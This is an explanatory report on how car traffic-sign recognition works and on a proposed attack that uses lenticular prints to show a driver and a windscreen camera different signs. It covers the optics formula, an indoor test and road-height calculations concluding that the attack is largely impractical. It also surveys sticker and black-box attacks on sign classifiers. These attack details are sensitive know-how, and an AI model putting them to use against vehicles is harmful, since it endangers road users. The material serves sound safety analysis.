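# Road signs that a driver and a car's camera read differently

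## How do a driver and a car's camera each read a sign?

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is the part of a car's software that finds road signs in camera images and identifies them. It is now common. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 car brands that sold best in the United States in 2023 and found direct evidence that at least 13 use a windscreen camera for TSR.

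A driver and a car's camera, with its software, can both read a road sign, and they mostly agree. When they disagree, the cause may be dirt, a bend or a parked van, but someone may also have designed the sign to be read differently. For example, a lenticular print is a picture under a sheet of narrow lenses that changes with the viewing angle, so it can show the driver one thing and the camera another. Whether such a trick works depends on how the driver and the camera each recognise a sign, and an ordinary 50 speed-limit sign is the simplest example.

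### From video frame to speed limit

A car's camera sits behind the windscreen, usually beside the rear-view mirror. As the car approaches a round, red-rimmed 50 km/h sign on the right-hand verge, the sign grows in the video from a few pixels to a few dozen or more. The software has to find where in the frame the sign is, which is called detection, and identify which sign it is, which is called classification. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) treats these as separate tasks.

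The research pipeline in *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) first blurs the frame slightly to suppress noise and keeps only the edges, the lines along which brightness changes abruptly. It then finds circles with a procedure called the circle Hough transform. Each edge point adds a count to every circle centre that could have produced it, and a point with many counts marks the centre of a circle. The program cuts out the patch of the frame around the circle, which removes the post, the houses, the neighbouring lane and most of the verge. It rescales the patch to 32 by 32 pixels, the fixed input size of the next stage. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 3,072 numbers.

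Those numbers go into a classifier, a model that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. This one is a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over the image in several layers. Training sets the filters' values using labelled pictures from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a 2011 collection of 51,839 cropped images of 43 types of sign. The network gives each type a confidence score. If the highest score is above a set threshold, the pipeline outputs that type, such as "speed limit 50". Otherwise, it discards the patch as a false detection.

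This works very well on GTSRB, where the network of Sitawarin and colleagues named 98.5% of the images correctly. According to the survey, an earlier network of the same type was the first to beat human results on the benchmark. But the signs in GTSRB have already been found and cropped, so these results cover only the classification step. When Sitawarin and colleagues ran a detector and classifier together on 900 full street scenes, the mean average precision was 77.1%. Both missed signs and false alarms lower this score.

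Newer systems replace the circle-finding step with a neural network. Some detectors, such as YOLO, locate and name objects in a single pass, while others, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions and then classify them. Carmakers keep their software closed, so the research pipeline illustrates the principle and does not describe any particular car. It also omits at least one feature of many cars on sale, which keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed the place where it applies. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation.

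### Why a logo gets a class

Suppose the circle on the verge is the round logo of a coffee chain. The detector finds it, since it is a circle, and the classifier receives its 32 by 32 pixels. The last layer of the network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, written $\phi_j$ for class $j$. A function called softmax then turns the logits into confidences:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{\phi_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{43} e^{\phi_k}}$$

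The 43 confidences always add up to one, and the list has no entry for "not a traffic sign". One of the 43 sign types therefore gets the highest confidence even when the picture shows no sign.

The top class's confidence depends only on the differences between the logits. If its logit exceeds each of the other 42 by $d$, its confidence is $e^d/(e^d+42)$. A lead of 2 gives about 15%, a lead of 5 gives 78%, and a lead of about 8.3 gives 99%. High confidence therefore means that one class is far ahead of the others, but it doesn't measure how much the object resembles a road sign.

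In normal traffic this does little harm. Sitawarin and colleagues made 100 versions of each of several logos, randomly changing the brightness, perspective and size. The classifier assigned the logos to different classes from one version to the next, with low confidence on average, while it classified real signs correctly every time or nearly every time, with confidence close to one. A system can use both differences by setting its confidence threshold close to one and ignoring any object whose class keeps changing from frame to frame.

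The car's system needs both a confidence threshold and a consistency test. The same experiment included plain single-colour discs, and the classifier often gave those high confidence too. But the class it assigned was arbitrary and shifted with small changes in orientation or brightness, so a threshold alone would let some discs through, while a consistency test would stop them. Anyone who wants a harmless-looking object to pass as a sign therefore needs it to get a high score that remains stable as the car approaches.

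### The driver's reading

Human eyes see sharply only in a patch about two degrees wide at the centre of gaze, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. A speed-limit sign is smaller than that for most of the approach. The draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, requires test signs to be at least 61 by 76 cm. A sign of that minimum size is just under one degree tall at 50 metres, so the driver can read the number only by looking straight at it.

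A driver has little time to read a sign. At 50 km/h a car covers 50 metres in 3.6 seconds, and the driver spends most of that time watching the car in front, the mirrors and any children on the pavement. The driver glances at the sign once, or perhaps twice. In the same 3.6 seconds, a camera that records 30 frames a second takes more than a hundred pictures of the sign.

A driver relies on knowledge in place of a hundred pictures. A blurred red ring at the edge of vision can suggest a limit or a prohibition because drivers know what signs look like and where road authorities put them, which is on a post beside the carriageway at a familiar height. They also know which numbers are likely, so they would expect a 50 at the edge of a town but not a 130 in a housing estate. Drivers understand that a red ring with an 80 on the back of a lorry refers to the lorry, but a tight crop of that ring may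 look just like a road sign.

Drivers can also usually tell from this knowledge which road a sign applies to. Software has more trouble with this. Rzeczpospolita's *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie*, a Polish newspaper article on speed assistance, notes that a car cannot always tell whether a visible sign applies to its own road or the one alongside. But expectations can also make drivers miss what a sign shows. A driver who expects the old limit can look at a new sign without taking in the number, and a driver who is not expecting a sign may never look.

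A driver and a car's camera can read the same sign differently for three reasons. First, the driver's eyes and the camera are in different positions, so they see the sign from slightly different angles. Second, they register different light at different times, because a camera takes separate short exposures and some sensors respond to wavelengths that people can't see. Third, the camera's software chooses from a fixed list of signs by scoring each one, while the driver relies on a glance and past experience of roads. A misleading sign can exploit any of these differences, and the defences depend on which one it exploits.

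### The vocabulary of attacks

Most of the research concerns the rules of decision, which also supply its vocabulary. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model misreads it while people see nothing that should change its meaning. In the survey's best-known case, Eykholt and colleagues attached a few black and white stickers to a stop sign. People saw a stop sign with some graffiti, but the classifier labeled it a speed limit 45 sign. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ the image of the sign and $y$ its true class. The altered image $\tilde{x}$ is adversarial if $f(\tilde{x}) \neq y$ although a person would still say $y$.

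A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class $T$, so it succeeds only if $f(\tilde{x}) = T$. An attacker who wants the classifier to read a 30 sign as 80 fails if it reads "no overtaking", even though that is also an error. This is a harder test than causing any error, and Sitawarin and colleagues count only targeted successes.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its weights, the numbers set by training. The attacker can use these to calculate whether lightening or darkening each pixel raises the wrong class's score, then change every pixel slightly in the direction that does. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge. Papernot and colleagues, whose 2017 work the survey describes as the first black-box attack on sign classification, could see only the label the model gave each picture. They used those labels to train a substitute model and attacked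 the substitute. Sitawarin and colleagues ran stricter black-box tests, in which the attacker cannot submit pictures to the target model.

Both approaches rely on transfer, which means that an attack made against one model also works on another. Lu and colleagues altered a stop sign until Faster R-CNN misread it, and the same alteration then worked on YOLO. Transfer is far from guaranteed, but it matters a great deal for real cars because their software is closed, so an attacker would normally have to prepare the sign on some other model.

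Wang and colleagues also sort attacks by their effect. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it report a sign that is not there. For any of these attacks, researchers report an attack success rate, the share of trials or video frames in which the attack works as intended. Success on ninety per cent of edited images on a computer is very different from success on ninety per cent of drives past a printed sign, so the rate means little unless the reader knows what the researchers counted.

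A lenticular print does not fit this scheme well. The classifier may correctly name the picture that reaches the camera, but the driver sees a different one.

### What the car does with the reading

The least intrusive way for a car to use its reading of a speed-limit sign is to show the limit on a screen. *Speed Assist*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual, describes three settings: no speed-limit warning, a displayed sign that grows when the car exceeds the limit, and the same display with a chime. It also tells drivers not to rely on the function to determine the limit.

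EU law requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance (ISA), a system that determines the speed limit and prompts the driver to keep to it. According to Rzeczpospolita, the obligation has covered newly approved models since July 2022 and, as a rule, all new cars since 7 July 2024. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which the European Commission amended in 2023, sets out the technical requirements. The system must show the limit at least whenever the car exceeds it, and must then either warn the driver or restrict the car's speed.

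In one permitted form of warning, a light flashes within 1.5 seconds. If the driver keeps speeding, a sound or a push from the accelerator pedal follows after six seconds above the limit, or after three seconds at 130% of the limit or more. A system that restrains the car's speed must start doing so within 1.5 seconds, mainly by reducing power, and the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder. Drivers can switch ISA off, but it turns back on the next time the car starts. The European Commission says the driver is always in full control of the car's speed.

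The system may get the speed limit from the camera, a digital map or both. The regulation requires it to recognise a numerical sign no later than two seconds after passing it. In a test drive on public roads, it must also have the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance and 80% of the distance on each of three types of road. These requirements apply only if the sign follows the national standard for design and position, nothing covers it, no damage or vandalism has materially changed its appearance, and the view of it is clear for at least one second. A pass is therefore evidence about ordinary signs in fair weather, but not about signs that somebody has tampered with.

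Cars make many mistakes even without an attacker. Infobae's *Bruselas estudia un sistema de control que frenaría el coche* (2026) cites an analysis by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-risk research organisation, in which ISA systems were between 74.3% and 90.3% accurate. The errors clustered on service roads and slip roads, at out-of-date roadworks signs, and in places such as tunnels where coverage fails. Infobae does not say whether the percentages are of signs or of kilometres, so they cannot be compared directly with the 90% in the regulation.

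The newest phase of the EU's vehicle safety rules took effect on 7 July 2026. *EU imposes sweeping car safety upgrades, eyes zero road deaths by 2050* (The Brussels Times, 2026) lists additions including emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists and a warning for distracted drivers, but no change to ISA. Infobae reported in December 2026 that the Commission was studying a system for 2030 that would prevent cars from exceeding the speed limit. A misread sign would matter more in such a car than in one that only beeps.

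Automated driving systems already use the speed limit to set the car's speed. Tesla's supervised driving system, long known as Full Self-Driving (FSD), performs most driving tasks while the driver watches the road, and it determines speed limits from cameras and map data, as Claims Journal (2026) reported. The Dutch vehicle authority approved it in April 2026. An EU-wide decision was still pending on 1 December, when the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026) named 15 December as a possible date for the vote.

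Johanna.be, a Belgian road-safety group, drove about 400 km with Tesla's system in July 2026, and The Straits Times reported the results in *Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). The car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches tested around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. The screen showed that the system had recognised the 30 signs at the roadside, but it often gave the limit as 50. Johanna.be campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, and its three-day test of one system cannot establish how common the fault is or whether the map caused it. But the test does show that a car can recognise a sign and still apply a different limit. This can also help the driver, because the car may use the limit on the map even when its classifier accepts a false sign.

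## How can one sign show two different pictures?

A lenticular print shows two pictures without a screen, motor or power supply. In the 1952 presidential campaign, Americans wore a lenticular badge that switched between the slogan "I Like Ike" and a portrait of Dwight Eisenhower as it moved. Walter Hess of Switzerland had applied for a patent on the method in 1912. His drawing, reproduced in Explain that Stuff's *Lenticular printing*, shows a sheet of small lenses sending a different image to each of two viewing positions.

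### Strips under lenses

A computer cuts two pictures of the same size, such as a "speed limit 60" sign and a "no overtaking" sign, into thin strips and alternates the strips from each. Printers call this interlacing. The combined picture looks jumbled on its own. A sheet of clear plastic, flat at the back and ridged at the front, lies on top of it. Each ridge is a long, narrow lens, shaped like a round rod split lengthwise, and covers one strip from each picture, so a strip is half as wide as a lens.

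Which strip each lens shows depends on the viewing angle. Lines of sight from a distant eye reach a lens almost parallel, and the curved surface bends them so that they meet in a thin line on the print. The eye sees only that line, magnified to fill the width of the lens. If the eye moves up, the line slides down. While the line is on the strip from the 60, the lens shows a piece of the 60. Once the line crosses onto the next strip, the lens shows a piece of "no overtaking". All the lenses do this together, so the pieces form a whole picture that changes from the 60 to "no overtaking".

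The change from one picture to the other is not perfectly sharp. Near the border both strips contribute, and Explain that Stuff shows a print on which two pictures are visible at once. A busy photograph can hide a faint second image, but the flat colours and hard edges of a road sign make one easier to notice.

Distance also matters, because a viewer close to a large print sees its top and bottom from different angles. For a sign 60 cm tall, the difference is 18 degrees at 1.9 metres and 1.4 degrees at 25 metres. From close up, part of the sign can show one picture while the rest shows the other. Printers reduce this problem by adjusting the strips for a particular viewing distance, but an approaching driver sees the sign from many distances in a few seconds.

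The method also works with more than two pictures. Some prints hold as many as 20, but each picture then has a narrower strip and is visible from a smaller range of angles. Each picture also loses detail, because a lens can show only one line of one picture at a time. *Constructing Printable Surfaces with View-Dependent Appearance* (Perroni-Scharf and Rusinkiewicz, 2023) lists this low resolution among the weaknesses of lens-based prints.

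The loss of detail hardly matters for a road sign with two pictures. If the lenses were one millimetre wide, a 60 cm sign would still have 600 lines, while the research classifier described above works with 32 rows of pixels. A driver with normal eyesight couldn't make out the individual lenses from more than about 3.5 metres away.

A surface can also produce this effect without lenses. Perroni-Scharf and Rusinkiewicz use a 3D-printed surface of tiny coloured bars, in which tall bars hide different shorter ones depending on the viewing direction. A program adjusts the height and colour of every bar until the computed view from each direction matches the desired picture as closely as possible. One of their surfaces has three different appearances. They also suggest a harmless use for cameras, in which a single small square could carry several AprilTags, which are printed markers for machines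 to read.

### Why the direction of the ridges matters

A ridge bends light only across its width, because its surface is straight along its length. A viewer who moves parallel to the ridges therefore keeps seeing the same strip. With vertical ridges, the picture changes as the viewer moves sideways, and with horizontal ridges, it changes as the viewer moves up or down.

Three-dimensional lenticular prints need vertical ridges, because a person's eyes sit side by side and each must see a slightly different view. If a print that flips between two pictures had vertical ridges, the left eye could see the 60 while the right eye saw "no overtaking" near the angle where the picture changes. Horizontal ridges avoid this because both eyes are at about the same height, and the paper maker Sappi says flip prints work best with horizontal ridges.

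The direction of the ridges also determines whether a sign can use the difference in sideways position or in height between the driver and the camera. The driver sits on one side of the car and the camera is near the middle, so upright ridges could in principle show them different pictures. But the sideways angle also depends on the lane and on every bend, and it changes a great deal as the car approaches. A sign three metres to one side of the driver's path is 3 degrees off the line of travel at 50 metres and 17 degrees off at 10 metres. With horizontal ridges, the picture depends mainly on the viewer's height and distance, and little on sideways position.

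### The attack proposed in DARTS

In 2018, Sitawarin and colleagues proposed using lenticular printing to mislead traffic sign recognition (TSR), and they say they were the first to explore it for this purpose. Their method relies on the difference in height between the camera and the driver's eyes. They expect the camera to be higher, for example on top of the car.

The attacker chooses a standard traffic sign for the camera to see. The driver's picture can be another traffic sign, a logo or any other design of the same size. *Rogue Signs*, a poster on the same work by Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, sketches an example in which the sign shows "speed limit 60" to the driver and "no overtaking" to a self-driving car's camera.

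Two angles determine which picture the driver and the camera each get. Both are measured from a line that runs straight out from the face of the sign. The angle to the driver's eye is $\theta_1$, and the angle to the camera is $\theta_2$. With horizontal ridges, only the vertical part of each angle matters. The difference $|\theta_1 - \theta_2|$ is the angular separation between the driver's eye and the camera, measured at the sign.

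How much separation the attack needs depends on the lens, through a quantity called the full angle of observation, $O$. This is the range of viewing angles within which a lens shows only the strips directly beneath it. Beyond that range the strips under the neighbouring lens come into view, and the pictures repeat. The formula is:

$$O = 2\left(\sin^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p}{2r}\right) - \sin^{-1}\!\left(\frac{n\,\sin\!\left(\sin^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p}{2r}\right) - \tan^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p}{h}\right)\right)}{n_a}\right)\right)$$

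The symbols describe the sheet and the air in front of it:

- $p$ is the pitch, the width of one lens.
- $r$ is the radius of the lens's curved surface.
- $h$ is the distance from the printed back of the sheet to the groove where two lenses meet.
- $n$ is the refractive index of the lens material, which measures how strongly it bends light.
- $n_a$ is the refractive index of air. The paper gives 1.003, although the usual value is about 1.0003. The slip changes $O$ by only a fraction of a degree.

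The formula is based on the most slanted ray that a lens can send out correctly, which starts at one edge of the printed area under the lens and leaves through the opposite edge of the lens. The ray travels $p$ sideways and $h$ forwards inside the plastic, so it slants by $\tan^{-1}(p/h)$. At that edge, the lens surface is tilted by $\sin^{-1}(p/2r)$. The difference between the tilt and the slant is the angle at which the ray meets the surface. Snell's law, the rule for how light bends between two materials, then gives the larger angle at which the ray leaves. Subtracting that larger angle from the tilt gives the ray's final direction relative to straight ahead. A mirror-image ray leaves on the other side, so the total range is twice this final angle.

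Suppose the tilt at the edge is 62.1 degrees, the slant inside the plastic is 43.4 degrees and the refractive index is 1.557. The ray meets the surface at 18.7 degrees and leaves it at about 29.9 degrees, which is 32.2 degrees from straight ahead. $O$ is then a little over 64 degrees. The formula depends only on the ratios between the lengths, so making every dimension of the sheet ten times larger doesn't change $O$.

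### How far apart the driver and the camera must be

Sitawarin and colleagues used lenses with an $O$ of 49 to 50 degrees. The two pictures share this range, so each fills a band about 25 degrees wide. For the attack to succeed, the paper requires the angular separation to satisfy

$$\frac{O}{4} \le |\theta_1 - \theta_2| \le \frac{O}{2}$$

during the whole approach. With $O = 50$ degrees, that means 12.5 to 25 degrees.

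A simple model shows where these limits could come from. In it, the sign shows the 60 across 25 degrees, "no overtaking" across the next 25 degrees, and then the 60 again across another 25 degrees. If the driver and the camera are 25 degrees apart, they are in different bands wherever the borders lie. If they are 12.5 degrees apart, they are in different bands for only half of the possible border positions. Beyond 25 degrees the proportion falls again, because the driver and the camera can be in bands of the 60 on either side of the "no overtaking" band. For a separation $s$ of up to $O/2$, the proportion of border positions that put them in different bands is $2s/O$.

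In this model, the lower limit is the separation at which the driver and the camera have even odds of seeing different pictures, not a physical threshold. A smaller separation can work if a border lies between them, but both would then be close to that border, where the two pictures mix. With a separation of 12.5 degrees, each can be about 6 degrees away from it. A separation inside the limits can still fail, because two viewers 17 degrees apart can both fit into one 25-degree band and see the same picture.

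The border must also stay between the driver and the camera as the car moves, or the driver will see the sign switch pictures. For simplicity, Sitawarin and colleagues consider a flat road and a sign at the driver's eye height. The driver's angle $\theta_1$ then stays at zero throughout the approach, so the whole separation has to come from the camera's angle. Whether a car's camera ever reaches such an angle in traffic depends on road geometry, which the optical formula doesn't cover.

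### The indoor experiment

To test the idea, the team made three lenticular signs, each combining two traffic signs, and stuck them on a cupboard indoors. They used a standard phone camera in place of both the driver's eyes and the car's camera. They photographed the signs from 1.9 metres away at three heights and ran the pictures through the recognition pipeline. In all nine cases the classifier identified the sign visible from that height, with a confidence of 1.0.

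| Camera height | Viewing angle | Left sign | Middle sign | Right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 8° | Speed limit 60 | Turn left | Turn right |
| 0.8 m | 25° | No overtaking | Speed limit 60 | Turn left |
| 0.5 m | 33° | No overtaking | Speed limit 60 | Turn left |

The heights and angles are roughly consistent with sign centres about 1.7 metres above the floor, which would put the phone below them every time.

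Between 1.5 and 0.8 metres, the viewing angle changes by 25 − 8 = 17 degrees. This is between 12.5 and 25, so the theory predicts different pictures, and all three signs changed. Between 1.5 and 0.5 metres, the angle changes by 33 − 8 = 25 degrees, exactly the upper limit, and again all three signs changed. Between 0.8 and 0.5 metres, it changes by only 33 − 25 = 8 degrees, so the theory predicts similar pictures, and none of the signs changed.

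The observations match the theory but barely test its exact limits. For each sign, one border between 8 and 25 degrees explains all three readings. If the border had been between 25 and 33 degrees, the phone would have recorded the same picture from 1.5 and 0.8 metres, even though those views are 17 degrees apart, well inside the limits. The upper limit is also uncertain. If $O$ was 49 degrees, the limit was half that, 24.5 degrees, so the pair of views 25 degrees apart was just outside the permitted range, yet the signs still changed. It would take photographs from many more angles to find where each sign changes and how wide the mixed zone is.

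The experiment is better evidence for the more basic point that a lenticular print can hold two traffic signs, and that a camera can record either one clearly enough for a classifier to name it with full confidence.

The indoor photographs are much weaker evidence about roads. The phone was close to the signs, and the team moved it through a metre of height to make the picture change. At 0.8 and 0.5 metres, it was lower than the windscreen camera of an ordinary car. Harkness, a blogger who also considered lenticular signs, thought they should work against a camera at bumper height but asked whether a dashboard camera would be far enough below the driver's eyes. The photographs don't show whether it would be, and they were taken without motion, rain, sunlight on the plastic or headlights at night.

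The paper's drive-by tests also left out the lenticular signs, so there is no measured success rate for them on the road. In those tests, a car with a camera behind the windscreen approached flat posters showing altered traffic signs, logos and custom designs. The success rates of over 90% that the abstract reports for "our attacks" in real-world settings come from these posters, though a reader could easily take them to include the lenticular signs.

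### A correct reading of the wrong picture

The classifier made no mistake in any of the nine readings, so the lenticular sign is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. A person looking from the camera's position would read the sign the same way, and Sitawarin and colleagues stress that the deception comes purely from the viewing angle.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) concerns computer-generated objects that a car's software mistakes for a traffic sign. Under its criterion, an object counts as an attack only if people do not perceive it as that sign. An ordinary stop sign does not qualify because people and the model both read it correctly. A lenticular sign would qualify if a person judged it from the driver's seat, but not from the camera's position.

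A lenticular sign shows the camera a standard traffic sign, which carmakers build TSR to recognise. Since the attack doesn't rely on a classifier's error, the attacker needs no knowledge of the model and doesn't have to obtain its weights, or train a substitute model and hope the attack transfers. A more accurate classifier would read the false sign more reliably. The paper's logos and custom signs, by contrast, work only if a classifier misreads them.

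The confidence threshold and the consistency test don't help much, because a clear picture of a real sign passes both while the camera stays within one band of angles. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to cope with altered images, but these pictures aren't altered, and the paper calls the method completely ineffective against lenticular signs.

The attacker does need to know about the car's geometry. The print has to suit the heights of the driver's eyes, the camera and the sign itself above the road. Sitawarin and colleagues think an attacker could estimate the driver's eye height and the camera height from the height of the target vehicle. That may be easy for one known car, but on a public road the same sign faces low sports cars, vans and lorries. A print that shows the driver and the camera different pictures in one vehicle may show them the same picture in the next.

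### Later work

A limited search of the research literature found no replication of the lenticular experiment and no other test of a road sign that changes with the viewing angle. The table in the 2023 survey by Pavlitska and colleagues covers 19 papers with attacks on sign recognition, and only DARTS is listed with signs that look different from different angles. According to the survey, Morgulis and colleagues extended the DARTS method in 2019, but they used it to compute shadow-like alterations to speed-limit signs, which they tested in a drive-by experiment.

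The closest later work, *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), describes a fixed camouflage pattern on a vehicle that exploits how another car's view of it changes as they move. The pattern's appearance in the camera image changes with the viewing angle, which shifts the vehicle's detected position slightly in each frame. The tracking software then follows a movement that isn't happening, which can lead to a dangerous driving decision. The tests used nuScenes, a public collection of recorded driving scenes. This attack depends on one camera's angle changing over time, while a lenticular sign depends on the driver and the camera having different angles at the same moment.

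## Is the angle between driver and camera wide enough on a road?

The main difficulty for a lenticular road sign is that the angle between driver and camera is too small at road distances. In the indoor test, the phone was 1.9 metres from the signs, and lowering it by 70 cm changed the viewing angle by 17 degrees. At 25 metres, the same 70 cm changes it by about 1.6 degrees. Sitawarin and colleagues require 12.5 to 25 degrees between the driver's eye and the camera throughout the approach. In an ordinary car with a camera behind the windscreen, the vertical separation is about half a degree at 25 metres, and it never reaches 12.5 degrees.

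### How high are eyes, cameras and signs?

Highway engineers need a figure for the height of a driver's eyes because it determines how far ahead the driver can see over the crest of a hill. *Height of Driver’s Eye and Taillight Measurements from a Camera-Based Roadside Setup* (Dupuis, Chabani and colleagues, 2019) lists design values of 1.08 m in the United States, 1.05 m in the United Kingdom and 1.0 m in France. The Texas Department of Transportation uses 3.5 feet (1.07 m) in its *4.11 Sight Distance*.

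Most drivers' eyes are higher than 1.0 m. The French authorities chose that height because only 2.5% of drivers in an older American study had eyes below it. When Dupuis and colleagues filmed 400 vehicles on a divided highway near Rouen, the median eye height was 1.26 m, and 90% of the heights were between 1.16 and 1.42 m. The American fleet has grown taller. Bullough (2025), in *A Survey of Vehicle Forward Lighting System Mounting Height*, warns that estimates from one or two decades ago are unlikely to fit current vehicles, since more people now drive pickups and SUVs. In a presentation on headlight glare, Bullough (2025) reported that eye height rose 9% between 1996 and 2023.

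Camera heights are harder to establish. Surfsight's *ADAS Calibration*, the instructions for one add-on camera, gives only a minimum mounting height, 1 m above the ground. The calculations below assume 1.3 m for an ordinary car.

They assume a height of 1.9 m for a roof camera. *Combining geolocation and height estimation of objects from street level imagery* (2023) reports a higher estimated camera height of 2.18 m for its street pictures, which would fit a roof mount.

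In a truck, the driver's eyes may be above the camera, the reverse of the usual order. American highway design has used an eye height of 2.33 m for truck drivers. STTI's *Navistream camera how do I calibrate the ADAS on the dashcam*, a guide to a dashboard camera for vehicle fleets, requires the camera to be mounted at least 1.6 m above the ground. At that minimum height, the camera would be 73 cm below the truck driver's eyes. Using the minimum favors the attacker, because a camera mounted closer to eye level would have a smaller gap.

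The height of a sign depends on where it stands. In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) requires the bottom edge to be at least 5 feet (1.5 m) above the road in rural areas and 7 feet (2.1 m) where people park or walk. Texas puts its roadside signs at 7 to 7.5 feet, according to TxDOT's *Mounting Height*. The British Department for Transport's *Traffic Signs Manual Chapter 1* gives 1.5 m as the normal minimum for the bottom of a speed-limit sign and 2.1 m over footways. For signs 60 to 76 cm tall, these minimums put the centre between about 1.8 and 2.5 m. The calculations use 2.1 m.

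### The separation from 50 metres to 5

Let $H$ be the height of the sign's centre, $h_1$ the height of the driver's eyes, $h_2$ the height of the camera and $d$ the distance to the sign, measured along a flat, straight road. The vertical separation is

$$\Delta = \left|\arctan\frac{H-h_1}{d} - \arctan\frac{H-h_2}{d}\right|$$

From 25 m away, a driver whose eyes are at a height of 1.1 m looks up at a 2.1 m high sign by $\arctan(1.0/25) = 2.29$ degrees. For a camera at 1.3 m, the angle is $\arctan(0.8/25) = 1.83$ degrees. The difference is 0.46 degrees, less than 1/27 of the minimum.

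The table repeats this calculation for other distances and vehicles. All of these angles were calculated for this report from the heights above, and none comes from a published road test.

| Distance to sign | Car driver's own angle | Separation, car with windscreen camera | Separation, car with roof camera | Separation, truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1.1° | 0.2° | 0.9° | 0.8° |
| 25 m | 2.3° | 0.5° | 1.8° | 1.7° |
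| 15 m | 3.8° | 0.8° | 3.1° | 2.8° |
| 10 m | 5.7° | 1.1° | 4.6° | 4.2° |
| 5 m | 11.3° | 2.2° | 9.0° | 8.3° |

The angle between driver and camera reaches 12.5 degrees at about 3.6 metres from the sign for the roof camera and 3.3 metres for the truck. At 50 km/h, a car covers 3.6 metres in about a quarter of a second.

For the windscreen camera it never gets there. A rule for subtracting arctangents turns the formula into

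$$\tan\Delta = \frac{|h_2-h_1|\,d}{d^2+(H-h_1)(H-h_2)}$$

When the eyes and the camera are both below the sign's centre, the angle between their lines of sight is greatest at $d=\sqrt{(H-h_1)(H-h_2)}$. In the windscreen example, the angle reaches its maximum of 6.4 degrees at 0.89 metres from the sign. At shorter distances, both lines of sight become so steep that the angle shrinks again.

At longer distances the $d^2$ term dominates, so the sign's height hardly matters and the separation in degrees is roughly 57 times the height gap divided by the distance. For a separation of 12.5 degrees at 25 metres, the camera would have to be about 5.5 metres above the driver's eyes.

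The angle for a windscreen camera is still too small at other plausible heights. It peaks at 9.6 degrees for a sign centred at 1.8 m and 4.4 degrees for one at 2.5 m. With the median eye height from Rouen, 1.26 m, the eyes and the camera are 4 cm apart, and the angle at 25 metres falls to 0.09 degrees. A roof camera at 2.18 m does slightly better than one at 1.9 m, reaching 12.5 degrees at 4.9 metres. Even the bumper-height camera that Harkness had in mind, if it is 0.5 m above the road, reaches 12.5 degrees only between about 1.8 and 0.9 metres from the sign.

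### What is still in view at close range

A forward camera may lose sight of the sign before the angle between driver and camera is wide enough. Continental's *Multi Function Mono Camera MFC525* has a 110-degree field of view, so it sees 55 degrees to either side of straight ahead. A narrower model, Dahua's *Front-view Monitoring Camera (ADAS Camera)*, covers 56 degrees, or 28 to either side. If the sign is 3 metres to the side of the camera's path, its centre leaves the wide view when it is 2.1 metres ahead and the narrow view when it is 5.6 metres ahead. A roof camera would therefore still see the sign 3.6 metres ahead only if it had the wide view.

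Many signs stand farther from the road. FHWA recommends at least 12 feet (3.7 m) between the edge of the traffic lanes and a sign on a post. For a car in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane, that puts the sign's centre about 5.8 metres to the side. The sign then leaves the wide camera's view when it is still 4.1 metres ahead, and the narrow camera's view at 10.9 metres, both too early for a roof camera at 1.9 m. A vehicle with cameras facing sideways could keep the sign in view for longer.

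The driver should have finished reading the sign well before this. According to the Department for Transport, drivers should not have to turn their eyes more than ten degrees from the road ahead, so they need to have read the whole message before the sign reaches that angle. A sign 3 metres to the side reaches it when the car is about 17 metres away. At that distance, the angle between driver and camera is 0.7 degrees for the windscreen camera and 2.7 degrees for the roof camera. The driver therefore reads the sign while the camera has nearly the same view of it, and has usually looked away by the time the two views differ enough.

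### Can the sideways offset help?

A print with vertical ridges might seem the better choice if the driver's eyes and the camera are 40 cm apart sideways, because that is twice the height gap in the windscreen example.

It helps a little at long range. If the sign is 3 metres to the side of the camera's path and 3.4 metres to the side of the driver's, the horizontal angle between their lines of sight is 0.9 degrees at 25 metres and 2.1 degrees at 10 metres. The angle never exceeds 3.6 degrees, because both lines of sight turn sideways as the car approaches the sign. With the larger American offset, the maximum is about 2 degrees.

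An attacker could slant the ridges to use both the vertical and the sideways offset between driver and camera. If the driver's eye and the camera are 20 cm apart in height and 40 cm apart sideways, the straight-line distance between them is 45 cm, which gives an angle of at most about one degree at 25 metres. The visible picture would then also depend on the car's position in its lane and on every bend in the road.

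### Both may see the picture change

A separation below 12.5 degrees can still work while the border between the two pictures lies between the driver and the camera. But as the car approaches the sign, the driver's angle grows from 1.1 degrees at 50 metres to 11.3 degrees at 5 metres. The camera's angle grows too, so the driver and the camera may both cross the border.

Suppose the picture changes at 5 degrees. The driver's eyes, 1.0 m below the centre of the sign, reach that angle at $1.0/\tan 5^\circ = 11.4$ metres. The windscreen camera, 0.8 m below the centre, reaches it at 9.1 metres. Between those distances, the driver sees the second picture while the camera still sees the first. This lasts for 2.3 metres, which takes 0.16 seconds at 50 km/h, or about five frames at 30 frames a second. The camera is also slightly ahead of the driver, and a gap of half a metre cuts the interval to about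 0.13 seconds. Some cars store a sign after detecting it, so even a brief reading may matter, but the driver would have a chance to see the sign change.

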